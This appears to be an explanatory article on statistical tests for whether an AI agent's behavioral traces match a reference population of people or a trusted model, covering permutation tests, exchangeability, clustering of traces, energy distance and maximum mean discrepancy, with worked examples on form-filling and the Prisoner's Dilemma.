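# Statistical tests of whether an AI agent behaves like a reference population

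## What is being compared, and what "indistinguishable" can mean

In a behavioral comparison test, an auditor collects recordings of an AI agent and of a reference it should resemble, then uses statistics to check whether the two sets differ by more than chance would produce. The agent is usually a large language model (a program trained on text to produce text), often with tools such as a browser or a database. The reference may be a group of people, one person, or another model that the auditor trusts.

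People need such tests when an agent takes the place of something else. Developers of customer-service agents test them on simulated users, language models that play the customer, because recruiting real customers for every trial costs too much. Market researchers ask survey questions of models that answer in the character of a described respondent. Programmers who buy access to a well-known model through a reseller cannot see which model replies. Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* that a dishonest reseller can substitute a cheaper model and still charge full price.

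When simulated users match real people poorly, results that depend on them are distorted. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) compared 451 people, who played the customer in 165 airline and retail tasks, with 31 simulated users. The simulated users were more cooperative and more uniform than the people, and the customer-service agent succeeded more often with them. On an index from 0 to 100 that combines six measures of resemblance, the best simulator scored 76.0, while separate groups of people scored 92.7 against one another. Results also vary between simulators. In *Lost in Simulation* (2026), one agent's success rate differed by nearly 9 percentage points depending on which of two versions of Claude Sonnet played the user.

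### Traces, features and the null hypothesis

A trace records the actions, messages and timings of one agent or person on one task, in a single run or session. The reference population is the people, or the trusted model, whose behavior the auditor compares with the agent's. A feature is any quantity the auditor computes from a trace. For people who build web apps and games with an agent's help, *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) uses features such as words per turn, turns per session and the share of turns that contain a question.

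In a small invented data set, four runs of an agent and four people fill in the same online form. The feature is the number of checks each one makes before submitting.

| Group | Checks before submitting | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | 1, 2, 2, 3 | 2 |
| People | 4, 5, 6, 9 | 6 |

The people made four more checks on average than the agent. The agent may tend to check less, or all eight numbers may come from one distribution and the agent's may be lower by chance. A two-sample test assesses whether two sets of observations come from the same distribution. The null hypothesis is the assumption that the test can reject, here that agent traces and human traces have the same distribution.

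*Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests* (Lopez-Paz and Oquab, 2016) describes the procedure in four steps. First, the auditor chooses a significance level α, often 0.05 by convention. Second, the auditor computes a statistic, a number that grows as the samples move apart, such as the difference in means, which is 4 here. Third, the auditor computes the p-value, the probability of a statistic at least as large as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. Fourth, the auditor rejects the null hypothesis if the p-value is below α.

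Every null hypothesis covers a specific set of tasks. In the reseller case, Miao and colleagues fix a list of requests in advance, and their null hypothesis is that the reseller's service and the official one have the same distribution of responses to each request on the list. The hypothesis is false if the distributions differ on even one listed request, regardless of whether they differ on requests outside the list.

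The auditor makes a type I error by rejecting a true null hypothesis, which means judging a faithful copy to be different. If the test's assumptions hold, the long-run rate of this error is at most α. A type II error is failing to reject a false null hypothesis, so that a poor copy passes the test. Power is the probability that the test detects a real difference of a given size, or one minus the probability of a type II error. It rises with the size of the difference and the number of traces. With only four traces per side, the test has little power to detect anything but a very large difference.

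People often misunderstand these definitions. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 55 studies with more than 15,000 participants and found persistent misreadings among students, researchers and statistics teachers. A common mistake is to read the p-value as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The calculation assumes the null hypothesis, so it cannot give that probability. *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* (Greenland, Senn and colleagues, 2016) stresses that the calculation also rests on many other assumptions, including how the analyst collected the data and chose which results to report. If the people filled in the form on a slow connection and the agent did not, a tiny p-value may reflect the difference in connection speed.

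The worst misreading for an auditor who hopes to find a match is to treat a large p-value as evidence of one. *The ASA's Statement on p-Values* (Wasserstein and Lazar, 2016) gives the American Statistical Association's position that a large p-value is not evidence for the null hypothesis, because many other hypotheses may fit the data as well or better. With four traces on each side, a p-value of 0.4 is compatible with both identical behavior and a sizable difference. To claim that the two sides are close, an auditor has to state beforehand how large a difference counts as negligible.

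### Three claims under one word

People who call an agent "indistinguishable" from a population may mean that its runs, taken together, have the same distribution as the population's traces. They may mean only that it could pass as a member of the population. Or they may mean that it reproduces a particular person's behavior. An agent can satisfy any one of these claims and fail another.

The Prisoner's Dilemma shows the difference between them. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each does better by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose that half of a population always cooperates and the other half never does, while the agent cooperates with probability one half on each round, independently of earlier rounds. If the auditor records one round per trace, the probability of cooperation is one half for both the population and the agent, so the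 distributions are identical and no number of traces will reveal a difference.

With two rounds per trace, the agent's traces no longer match the population's. Each person cooperates twice or defects twice, while the agent does one of each in half of its runs. Over k rounds, the agent makes the same choice every time with probability 2^(1−k), which is 1 in 512 for ten rounds. If a trace is equally likely to come from a person or the agent, the best possible judge identifies its source with probability 1 − 2^(−k), which is 50% for one round, 75% for two and 99.9% for ten. The average cooperation rate is one half for both the people and the agent, for any number of rounds.

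An agent that always cooperates passes as a member of the population over any number of rounds, since half of the members do the same. It fails badly as a model of the population, because it would cooperate in all of a hundred runs, while only about fifty of a hundred people would cooperate. An agent that tosses a coin once, before the first round, and sticks with the outcome matches the population's distribution exactly. But as a model of Ann, who always cooperates, it is wrong in half of its runs, while the agent that always cooperates matches her perfectly.

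In *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents*, Ferraz de Arruda, Gracia Lázaro and colleagues (2026) had language-model agents play a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma that an earlier team had run with people. In that experiment, each person played against their neighbors on a network. Of nine models, the researchers kept the one whose average cooperation came closest to the human average. On a grid-shaped network, the people cooperated 36.8% of the time and the agents 29.1%, but the standard deviation of individual cooperation rates was 0.170 among people and 0.069 among agents.

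Their baseline is a set of imaginary players who cooperate at random at the population's average rate, much like the coin-tossing agent in the example. On a network where some players had many more neighbors than others, the imaginary players were closer to the human spread of individual cooperation rates (a distance of 0.074) than the language models were (0.091). When the connections changed at random every round, the language models were closer (0.109, against 0.126 for the imaginary players). So the language models were not reliably better than the random players at reproducing how people differ from each other.

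Turing's imitation game tests whether an agent can pass as a member of the population, and variety plays almost no part in that. Hashimoto, Zhang and Liang (2019), in *Unifying Human and Statistical Evaluation for Natural Language Generation*, imagine a model that can produce only one sentence, a perfectly good one. A judge who sees one sentence at a time, and does not know the model, can distinguish its output from human writing no better than a flawless model's output. Their experiments found a milder form of this effect. When they made a headline-writing model favor its most likely words, its score from human ratings rose from 0.58 to 0.92, where 1 means indistinguishable from human writing. A score that also used the model's probabilities, and so could reflect missing variety, fell from 0.53 to 0.26.

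Whether a judge can tell the agent from a person therefore depends largely on what the judge knows and how much the judge sees. A judge who knows that the agent always cooperates can label every cooperator "agent" and be right 75% of the time. *Outcome Indistinguishability* (2020), a theoretical paper on prediction, defines a model as indistinguishable from nature only relative to a stated class of distinguishers, the procedures that try to tell the two apart. More samples help a distinguisher, but within limits. For suitable classes, an advantage of ε from m samples implies an advantage of at least ε/m from a single sample. This bound applies to separate draws, whereas ten rounds by one person are a single draw of a ten-round trace. The coin-tossing agent can therefore be undetectable on one round and nearly certain to be detected on ten.

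A separate draw from an agent is also ambiguous, because it can mean a rerun of the same prompt or a run with a different profile. Suchecki and Florès (2026), in *Answering the persona, not the person*, built 14,000 synthetic survey respondents, each from the recorded attributes of one real respondent in the European Social Survey. Rerunning the model on the same profile produced only 12% as much variation in answers as there is among real people who share a profile. A hundred runs of one prompt are therefore a poor substitute for a hundred people, and the auditor has to say whether the claim concerns reruns or a set of different profiles.

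Testing whether a model matches particular people requires another kind of data, in which each prediction is paired with a known individual's own answer. In *Item-Mean Surrogates*, Ahn, Mao and Lee (2026) show that randomly reassigning a question's predictions among the participants removes the link to the individual but leaves the mean and the distribution unchanged. In one of their data sets, the model's predictions explained 4.44% of the variance in how people departed from the average answer, and at most 0.036% after shuffling, so the link was real but weak. Of the 52 applied studies they classified, 35 had checked only averages, 11 had checked distributions, and 6 had compared predictions with each participant's own answers.

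Predictions can also get the distribution wrong while preserving information about individuals. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026) note in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* that predictions may all be too high and still rank people correctly. No one should expect a perfect score, because people change their answers. In the data set where participants answered the same questions twice, Ahn and colleagues estimated that 61.2% of the variance in those departures was stable.

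High accuracy can hide all this. *Mind the Gaps* (2026) describes "digital twins", models given long records of one person's earlier answers. They reached 0.717 accuracy, or 87.7% of the human ceiling, but on new material their answers correlated with their human counterparts' answers at only about 0.20.

### What a comparison of means misses

An agent that made six checks on every run would exactly match the mean of the four people in the table but have none of their spread. Two distributions can also have the same mean and spread but different shapes. Lopez-Paz and Oquab tried several tests on samples from a normal distribution and a heavier-tailed one, both rescaled to the same mean and variance. The Wilcoxon–Mann–Whitney test did worst because it compares average ranks, which are the same for both distributions.

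A mean also hides the order of events. Two traces with six checks each look the same in the table, even if one person checked after every field and the other checked six times at the end. In the network experiment, Ferraz de Arruda and colleagues found that people cooperated more when more of their neighbors had just cooperated. On the grid, agents that had just defected cooperated less when more of their neighbors had cooperated.

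A comparison can also cover joint patterns, meaning how features vary together. Across 15 attitude questions, Suchecki and Florès found that the human answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions and the synthetic ones along about five. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) scores the correlations between traits separately from the distribution of each trait. It also compares kinds of error, since two groups can get the same number of puzzles wrong while only one falls for the tempting wrong answer.

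A model that matches human behavior in one setting may not match it in another. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), the human cooperation rate was 56.1% with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing partners. The model Phi was fairly close to the human rate with fixed partners but differed substantially from it with changing ones.

An agent can match the population on a feature because of a fault. Zhou, Hsu and colleagues deliberately cut some simulated sessions short, which gave the simulated users less chance to inspect the work and ask for corrections. Their simulator normally took more turns than real users do, so the cut brought session lengths closer to the human ones, and the scores for resemblance to the population went up.

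Adding features helps, but passing a test on them doesn't show that a model is good. Hashimoto and colleagues prove that a judge who sees only a chosen set of features never does better than one who sees everything, so a test on those features can reveal a poor model but can also miss differences that the features don't capture.

The evidence on how well agents meet these claims comes from mathematical theory, experiments with recruited participants, comparisons with records of real users, audits of deployed models, and studies with human judges.

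## Permutation tests

In the form-filling example, the people made four more checks on average than the agent. To find out how often chance alone would produce a gap that large, an auditor can run a permutation test, which reshuffles the labels "agent" and "person" among the recorded traces. With eight traces, the auditor can do this by hand.

1. Compute the statistic on the real data. Here it is the absolute difference between the two means, which is 4.
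2. Pool the eight values (1, 2, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 9) and remove the labels.
3. List every way of giving the label "agent" to four of the eight traces. There are 70.
4. Compute the statistic for each of the 70 assignments.
5. Take as the p-value the share of assignments whose statistic is at least 4.

Only two of the 70 assignments qualify: the observed split, which gives the agent the four lowest values, and the reverse, which gives them to the people. The two-sided p-value is therefore 2/70, or about 0.029. An auditor who had predicted before seeing the data that the agent would check less could count only the observed split and report 1/70.

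The next most extreme split exchanges the 3 and the 4, which reduces the difference to 3.5. If the auditor had recorded that split, four assignments would have counted and the p-value would have been 4/70, or 0.057. So with four traces on each side, a two-sided test of means at the 0.05 level rejects only when the two groups do not overlap.

The number of assignments puts a floor under the p-value, however large the difference is.

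| Traces in each group | Assignments | Smallest two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| 3 and 3 | 20 | 0.10 |
| 4 and 4 | 70 | 0.029 |
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 0.008 |
| 8 and 5 | 1,287 | 0.0008 |

When the groups differ in size, swapping their labels would give each group the wrong number of traces. A split therefore has no mirror image, so the last row is 1/1,287 rather than 2/1,287.

Zheng, Luo and Luu (2026), in *Social Interaction Breaks Replicate Independence in Controlled-Clone LLM Agents*, report results from both ends of this table. They let eight copies of one model discuss a budget for 30 rounds and measured how far the copies' answers to an unrelated personality questionnaire moved. In one scenario, each of the eight runs with discussion showed more movement than any of the five runs without it, so the p-value was the smallest possible, 0.0008. A side experiment with a simpler form of memory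 found a larger gap, 1.71 points against 0.92 in the main comparison, but its p-value was 0.10, the lowest possible with three runs per group.

### Why the test is exact, and what breaks it

If the agent's traces and the people's traces are independent draws from one distribution, then, given the eight values, all 70 ways of assigning the labels are equally likely. The chance that the real assignment is one of the two most extreme is therefore exactly 2/70. This result doesn't require a large sample or a bell-shaped distribution.

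Permutation tests rely on exchangeability, which means that reordering the traces does not change their joint distribution. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) describes a permutation test as a test of exchangeability, valid for any statistic that the analyst fixes before seeing the data. Ritzwoller, Romano and Shaikh (2024) note in *Randomization Inference* that the observations need not be numbers and can come from any sample space, so an auditor can shuffle whole traces as long as some statistic compares the two groups.

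"Exact" here means that the rate of false alarms never exceeds α, though it can be lower. With four traces a side and α = 0.05, the rate is at most 2.9%, because no attainable p-value lies between 0.029 and 0.05. Tied values can lower it further, as Hemerik and Goeman (2014) explain in *Exact testing with random permutations*.

The 70 assignments also appear in an experiment by Ronald Fisher, in which a colleague tried to tell whether the milk or the tea had gone into the cup first. Fisher prepared four cups each way and served them in random order, so a taster with no such ability had a 1 in 70 chance of sorting them all correctly. *Another look at the Lady Tasting Tea* (Hemerik and Goeman, 2019) classifies this as a randomization test, not a permutation test, because Fisher himself randomized the cups. An auditor can't randomly assign a participant to be a person or a language model, so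 exchangeability is an assumption about how the auditor collected the traces. It fails if, for example, only the people had a slow connection.

A permutation test is exact for the hypothesis that the two distributions are identical, but many auditors want to know only whether the means are equal. If they report the result as a test of equal means, the false positive rate can be far from the nominal level when the groups differ in both size and variance. If σ² is a group's variance and n is its size, the true variance of the difference in means is σ²(agent)/n(agent) + σ²(people)/n(people). Ritzwoller and colleagues show that, in large samples, shuffling reproduces this formula with the two group sizes exchanged.

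If an auditor compares 100 agent runs with a standard deviation of 1 to ten people with a standard deviation of 3, the difference in means has a true variance of 0.91. Its variance across shuffles is only about 0.19, so ordinary differences look extreme. By a normal approximation, an auditor who tests at 5% would report a difference in means about 37% of the time when the means are equal. This situation is likely in practice, since agents are cheap to run and often less varied than people. The rejection is correct because the distributions differ, but *Exact and asymptotically robust permutation tests* (2013) warns that analysts may misread it as a difference in means, or even get the direction of the difference wrong. Equal group sizes largely remove the problem, as does dividing the difference by its estimated standard error in every shuffle. The division keeps the test exact for identical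 distributions and makes it approximately valid for equal means in large samples.

### Shuffling the right unit

Traces from the same person resemble each other, and shuffling traces one by one breaks up these groups. Suppose that half of all people always check twice and the other half always check six times. An agent that receives a fresh random profile for each simulated user reproduces this mix exactly, so the null hypothesis is true. An auditor records five traces from each of two people and two simulated users.

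Often, one side has two frequent checkers and the other has one of each kind. Shuffling the 20 traces individually then gives a p-value of 0.033. If one side has two frequent checkers and the other has none, the p-value is about 0.00001. The two sides have the same make-up with probability 3/8, so the auditor raises a false alarm 62.5% of the time. Shuffling whole individuals instead allows only six assignments, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.33. The test then never rejects, which is right because the auditor has only four independent observations.

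Pseudoreplication is the mistake of treating repeated measurements of the same subject as independent. *The problem of pseudoreplication in neuroscientific studies* illustrates it with a test of whether two rats, each measured ten times, come from a population with a mean of 50. Treating the measurements as 20 independent values gives a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻⁷, while using one average per rat gives 0.287.

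The unit to shuffle depends on where the label varies. Each individual is either a person or an agent, so the label varies between individuals and the auditor moves all of an individual's traces together. If everyone did the same ten tasks, each set of ten traces stays in task order. *Permutation inference for the general linear model* calls this whole-block exchangeability. Shuffling this way is harder when some people supply two traces and others twenty. *Nonparametric Analysis of Clustered Multivariate Data* (2018) notes that only clusters of the same size can be swapped. Collecting the same number of traces from everyone avoids this problem.

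If each trace comes from a different individual and both groups did the same tasks, the auditor shuffles the group labels within each task (within-block exchangeability). This matters most when the agent did more of the easy tasks and the people more of the hard ones, because shuffling across tasks would make a difference in tasks look like a difference in behavior. When traces are grouped in two ways at once, for example by task and by website, *Finite-sample Valid Permutation Inference under Multi-way Clustering* (2026) gives a procedure that shuffles separately within each combination and remains valid with unequal numbers of traces.

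Restricting the shuffles leaves fewer possible assignments, which raises the smallest p-value the test can give. If the eight traces in the example came from two tasks, with two agent traces and two human ones in each, there would be 6 × 6 = 36 assignments instead of 70, and the smallest two-sided p-value would be 0.056. With more data, the loss of power is usually small. Winkler, Webster and colleagues (2015), in *Multi-level block permutation*, simulated independent data and found that restricted shuffling reduced power only slightly in most designs. They also analyzed brain scans and body measurements from about 500 people, many of them twins or siblings. Free shuffling turned up a few small regions of the cortex that seemed to be related to height, weight or body mass index. None of these findings was significant when the shuffles were restricted to fit the family structure.

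Shuffling labels within tasks tests whether the groups differ on the tasks the auditor used. To draw a conclusion about tasks in general, the auditor has to treat the task as the unit of analysis, because the gap between agent and people may vary from task to task. *Multilevel analysis quantifies variation in the experimental effect* simulated tests that ignore this variation and found false-alarm rates between roughly 20% and 50%. An auditor can instead compute one agent-minus-human difference per task and randomly flip the signs of these differences. If the differences are symmetric around zero under the null hypothesis, every pattern of signs is equally likely. With ten tasks there are 1,024 patterns, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is about 0.002.

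Another option is a standard-error formula adjusted for clusters, but it needs many clusters to be reliable. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, cites a usual minimum of about 50 and gives a real false-positive rate of 8% to 12% for nominal 5% tests with only 11 to 20 clusters. A permutation test over whole clusters controls the false-positive rate even with four clusters, although with so few it will detect very little.

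Agents that talk to each other can also form a single unit for shuffling. Zheng and colleagues shuffled whole runs rather than individual agents because the eight agents in each run shared a conversation.

### Random permutations and p-values of zero

With 20 traces on each side there are about 138 billion assignments, too many to list. The auditor draws a random sample of B permutations instead and counts the number b whose statistic is at least as large as the observed one. The p-value is

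p = (b + 1) / (B + 1).

The added ones count the observed assignment, which is one of the possible assignments and is always as extreme as itself. With B = 999, the smallest possible p-value is 0.001.

*Permutation P-values Should Never Be Zero* (Phipson and Smyth, 2010) shows that b/B, the share of shuffles whose statistic equals or exceeds the observed one, is not a valid p-value. If the null hypothesis is true and there are no ties, the observed statistic is equally likely to take any rank among the B + 1 values, so b = 0 happens with probability 1/(B + 1). A p-value of zero would mean that this result is impossible under the null hypothesis, but with 999 shuffles it happens in one test in a thousand. With 100 shuffles, rejecting when b/B is at most 0.05 gives a false-alarm rate of 6/101, or 5.9%. At the 0.01 level, the rate is 2/101, about twice what it should be.

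These errors are small in a single test but become serious when many tests are run. Phipson and Smyth consider 30,000 genes tested with 1,000 permutations each. Even if no gene differs between the groups, about 30 will get a p-value of exactly zero. No correction for multiple testing can remove them, because multiplying a p-value of zero leaves it at zero. An auditor who tests thousands of behavioral features would have the same problem.

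The choice of permutations also affects whether the test is valid. Some analysts used only "balanced" shuffles, which move exactly half of each group to the other side, because these seem to mix the data most thoroughly. On the eight traces, the largest difference in means that a balanced shuffle can produce is 2, so the observed 4 looks more extreme than it should. Hemerik and Goeman show that the usual proof of validity requires the permutations to form an algebraic group, so applying one after another must give a permutation that is also in the set. Balanced shuffles fail this condition and produce too many false alarms. *Permutation tests using arbitrary permutation distributions* (2022) corrects such cases by undoing one randomly drawn permutation before applying each of the others. An auditor who samples uniformly from all permitted shuffles doesn't need this correction.

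Drawing more permutations makes the p-value less noisy but adds no data. A million shuffles of the eight traces will still give about 0.029.

### The choice of statistic

Shuffling the data shows how a statistic behaves under the null hypothesis, even when that behavior is hard to guess. Ritzwoller and colleagues describe a well-known test of whether basketball players have "hot" streaks. Each player took 100 shots, and the statistic was the share of shots made after a run of hits minus the share made after a run of misses. In short sequences of purely random shots, this difference is below zero on average, not zero as one might expect. The original analysts in 1985 compared it with zero and found no streaks. Shuffling the order of each player's shots accounts for the bias, and it gave one player a p-value of 0.0008. The revised finding depended entirely on that player, and the remaining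 data were too few to show anything.

A permutation test can detect a difference only if its statistic is sensitive to that difference. If an agent made six checks on all four runs, the difference in means would be zero and the p-value would be 1. Comparing the ranges of the two groups instead would give a p-value of 10/70, or 0.14, which is more informative but still inconclusive with so few traces.

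Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, measured how much the choice of statistic matters for telling a language model from an altered copy. They compressed Llama-3 8B to four-bit precision and compared short texts from the two versions, using 25 prompts and about ten texts per prompt from each. A statistic based on how many positions in two texts hold the same token (a word or piece of a word) detected the change 93% of the time. One that counted only identical whole texts detected it 5% of the time, because two texts of 50 tokens are rarely the same. Both statistics are forms of the maximum mean discrepancy. An auditor can use this measure or the energy distance in a permutation test as easily as a difference in means. Gao and colleagues mostly calibrated their tests with fresh samples from the original model, but permutation gave the same trends.

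The auditor has to choose the test statistic before looking at the labeled results. Trying ten statistics and reporting the smallest p-value raises the false-alarm rate, unless the auditor repeats the whole search for every shuffle of the labels.

### Many runs of one agent

Whether a thousand runs of one agent count as a thousand observations depends on the claim being tested. If the claim is that this version of the model, with this prompt and these settings, has the same distribution of behavior as a population, then each run that starts afresh counts as one observation, because such runs are independent draws from that configuration. Under the null hypothesis, they are exchangeable with traces from different people.

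Repeated answers to one prompt can't be counted as separate units when the claim extends beyond the model and prompt that produced them. Lin (2025), in *From Prompts to Constructs*, accepts that such answers may be independent draws from one model's output, but argues that treating them as separate participants inflates the sample size. A related guide, *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025), bases the unit on the study's design: the model when a study compares models, the prompt when it compares wordings, and the run when it checks whether results repeat. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) applies this logic strictly, counting a prompt, its paraphrases and every text generated from them as one unit, which reduces 195 rows of one measurement to 75 units. An auditor who runs four prompts 250 times each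 to support a claim about prompts in general has 1,000 outputs but only four units.

Other prompts and settings would probably give different results. Lin describes a study of moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' apparent preferences. Gao and colleagues changed only the temperature, which controls how random a model's word choices are, from 1 to 0.5. Their test detected a difference between the two settings in every simulation, for all three models they tried. A match found at one temperature is therefore weak evidence of a match at another.

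Model versions are harder to control, because a provider can update a model without changing its name. Lin warns that researchers who collect data in several waves may end up comparing different systems. Zheng and colleagues had a similar problem with DeepSeek, one of the additional models they tested. They used different provider model identifiers for the runs with and without discussion, and did not record the exact versions. For DeepSeek, a difference between the two conditions could therefore come from the version or from the discussion, and reshuffling labels cannot separate the two effects.

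## Kernel and distance tests

Energy distance and the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) can detect differences in spread, shape and order that a difference in means would not show, because they compare whole traces in pairs. If the agent and the people behave alike, a trace should on average be as close to the other group's traces as to those of its own group.

### Energy distance

*Energy distance* (Rizzo and Székely, 2016) defines the two-sample statistic as 2A − B − C. A is the average distance between an agent trace and a human one, B the average distance between two agent traces, and C the average distance between two human traces. B and C include each trace's distance of zero from itself.

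In the form-filling example, the distance between two traces is the difference in their number of checks. Every person made more checks than the agent did on any run, so A equals the difference in means, 4. The distances between the six pairs of agent traces are 1, 1, 2, 0, 1 and 1. Counting each pair in both orders and including the four zero distances from each trace to itself gives B = 12/16 = 0.75. The same calculation for the people gives C = 32/16 = 2. The statistic is 2 × 4 − 0.75 − 2 = 5.25.

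Shuffling the labels gives a p-value of 2/70, or 0.029, as it did for the difference in means. Rizzo and Székely also suggest dividing the statistic by 2A, which puts it on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. Here that gives 0.66.

A test of means can't distinguish the agent that makes six checks on every run from the people. The energy statistic for this agent, however, is 2 × 1.5 − 0 − 2 = 1, because the people differ from each other and the agent's runs do not. With so few traces this is weak evidence, since 30 of the 70 splits give a statistic at least as large (p = 0.43). But the energy distance between two distributions with finite means is zero only if they are identical, so with enough traces the test would detect this agent.

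### Maximum mean discrepancy

MMD uses similarity in place of distance. A kernel is a function k that scores how similar two traces are. Squared MMD is the average similarity within the agent's traces, plus the average similarity within the people's, minus twice the average similarity between the groups:

MMD² = E[k(X, X′)] + E[k(Y, Y′)] − 2E[k(X, Y)].

X and X′ are independent agent traces, Y and Y′ are independent human traces, and E stands for the average over the distributions. Gretton, Borgwardt and colleagues (2012), in *A Kernel Two-Sample Test*, set out the general test and two ways to estimate this quantity from data. With m agent traces x and n human traces y, the biased estimator is

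(1/m²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, xⱼ) + (1/n²) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(yᵢ, yⱼ) − (2/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ k(xᵢ, yⱼ).

The first two sums pair each trace with itself, which inflates the similarity within groups and makes the estimate too high on average. The unbiased estimator leaves out these self-pairs and divides by m(m − 1) and n(n − 1) instead of m² and n². It is correct on average but can be negative. When the groups are the same size, both estimators rank the possible splits identically, so they give the same permutation p-value.

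A common choice is the Gaussian kernel, k(x, y) = exp(−(x − y)²/(2σ²)). It equals 1 for identical values and falls toward zero as they move apart, at a rate set by the bandwidth σ. With σ = 3, the average similarity in the form-filling data is 0.95 within the agent's traces, 0.74 within the people's and 0.47 between the groups. The biased estimate of MMD² is 0.75 and the unbiased one is 0.65. The p-value is again 2/70.

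A valid kernel must be positive definite, which means that k(x, y) is the dot product of two possibly infinite lists of features, one for each trace. MMD is the distance between the agent's average list and the people's average list, so it still compares means, but for many features at once. It is also the largest difference in means that any function in a certain class can produce, which is why it is called maximum mean discrepancy.

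Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, prove that energy distance is a special case of MMD, equal to twice the squared MMD for a kernel built from the distance. For counts of checks, one such kernel is the smaller of the two counts. Its averages are 1.625 within the agent's traces, 5 within the people's and 2 between the groups, so MMD² is 1.625 + 5 − 2 × 2 = 2.625, half the energy distance of 5.25. Sejdinovic and colleagues also found that other kernels in the same family can give more powerful tests. Some of these kernels come from raising the distances to a power between 0 and 2. Rizzo and Székely note that at exactly 2, the statistic responds only to differences in means.

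Permutation is usually a good way to calibrate an MMD test, though there are others. Gretton and colleagues derived thresholds that are valid for every distribution but very cautious. With four traces a side and a Gaussian kernel, one of these thresholds is 2.44 at the 0.05 level, but the MMD cannot exceed 1.41, so the test can never reject. They also compared gene measurements from normal and tumor tissue, with 25 samples of each and 12,600 measurements per sample. The tests with these thresholds never detected the difference, and neither did a t-test of the means. An MMD test with a threshold set by resampling the data missed the difference in only 1% of repetitions.

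### What a characteristic kernel guarantees

A kernel is characteristic if the MMD is zero only when the two distributions are identical. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) lists the Gaussian kernel as characteristic and the linear kernel, which multiplies the two values together, as one that is not. A linear kernel detects only differences in means. A polynomial kernel of degree two also detects differences in variance, but Gretton and colleagues note that it cannot distinguish two distributions with the same mean and variance, even if one has heavier tails.

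With a characteristic kernel, the test will eventually detect any fixed difference as the number of traces grows. The number needed depends on the difference, and no choice of kernel guarantees a maximum that is enough for every difference. Gretton and colleagues prove this with a construction that can be restated for agents. Suppose an agent has a library of 100 different recorded human traces and replays one at random on each run. An auditor who has never seen the library records ten runs. With probability 63%, the ten runs are all different and look exactly like traces from ten new people. With a library of 10,000 traces, that probability rises to 99.5%. The agent's distribution is very different from the population's because the agent can never produce a trace outside the library, yet no two-sample test could reliably detect the difference from ten runs.

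The guarantee also doesn't make a characteristic kernel the best choice for a small sample. When Gao and colleagues tested a compressed language model, a kernel that counts matching positions worked far better than one that counts identical texts, even though only the second is characteristic. A large p-value doesn't prove a match even with a characteristic kernel, so Liu and Gandy build separate tests for showing that an MMD is small.

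### Bandwidth

A Gaussian kernel with a very small bandwidth gives any two different traces a similarity near zero. With a very large bandwidth, all traces look almost the same, and what remains of the MMD is proportional to the squared difference in means. As a compromise, Gretton and colleagues set the bandwidth σ to the median distance between traces in the pooled sample. They call this a heuristic and leave the best choice open. The median distance is 3 in the original form-filling data and 1 when the agent always makes six checks. The table gives permutation p-values for both agents against the same four people.

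| Statistic | Agent: 1, 2, 2, 3 | Agent: 6, 6, 6, 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means (limit of a very wide Gaussian) | 0.029 | 1 |
| Energy distance | 0.029 | 0.43 |
| Gaussian kernel, median bandwidth | 0.029 | 0.14 |
| Identical counts only (limit of a very narrow Gaussian) | 0.43 | 0.14 |

The median rule does well on both agents here, and it leaves the permutation test exact, because the median distance in the pooled sample doesn't depend on the labels. It can fail when the traces form clusters. *Learning Deep Kernels for Non-Parametric Two-Sample Tests* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2020) uses an artificial data set of nine clusters that have the same centers in both samples but different shapes. The median mostly reflects the distances between clusters, so the bandwidth is too wide for the differences in shape. Even a well-tuned Gaussian kernel needs many samples to find these differences,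 because it applies one scale and one shape everywhere.

Behavioral data often have this structure, because traces of different tasks tend to lie far apart. Gao and colleagues avoid the problem by giving any two responses to different prompts a similarity of zero. The MMD is then an average of the MMDs for the individual prompts. An auditor of agents can treat tasks the same way, which suits a test that shuffles labels within tasks. The auditor may also need to rescale features. If one is a count of checks and another is a completion time in milliseconds, the times will otherwise determine almost all of the distances.

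### Kernels for action sequences

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the choice of kernel can completely determine the result. The table compares a population of constant cooperators and constant defectors with two agents over ten rounds. One agent tosses a coin before every round, while the other tosses it only once and so matches the population exactly.

| Kernel | MMD² from people, coin every round | MMD² from people, coin once |
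|---|---|---|
| Number of rounds with the same choice | 0 | 0 |
| Counts of adjacent pairs of choices | 20.25 | 0 |
| 1 if the whole traces are identical, otherwise 0 | 0.499 | 0 |

The kernel in the first row is the one that counts matching positions, also called a Hamming kernel. It responds only to how often each choice occurs in each round, which is half the time for the people and for both agents. No number of traces would let it separate the two agents. The other two kernels separate them because they register how a player's choices hang together. (Their values are on different scales, so 20.25 and 0.499 are not comparable.)

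The kernel that checks whether two traces are identical failed on Gao's texts but would work well here, because two people drawn at random from this population have the same ten-round trace half the time.

Kernels can also exaggerate a difference. If F stands for filling in a field and C for a check, the traces FCFCFC and CFCFCF don't match in any position, so the Hamming kernel gives them a similarity of zero. They are almost identical under a kernel that counts adjacent pairs of actions. Counting pairs is probably better for an agent that sometimes makes one extra click at the start, but it misses patterns that span more than two actions. Counting every run of consecutive actions, of any length, gives a characteristic kernel but takes much more computation.

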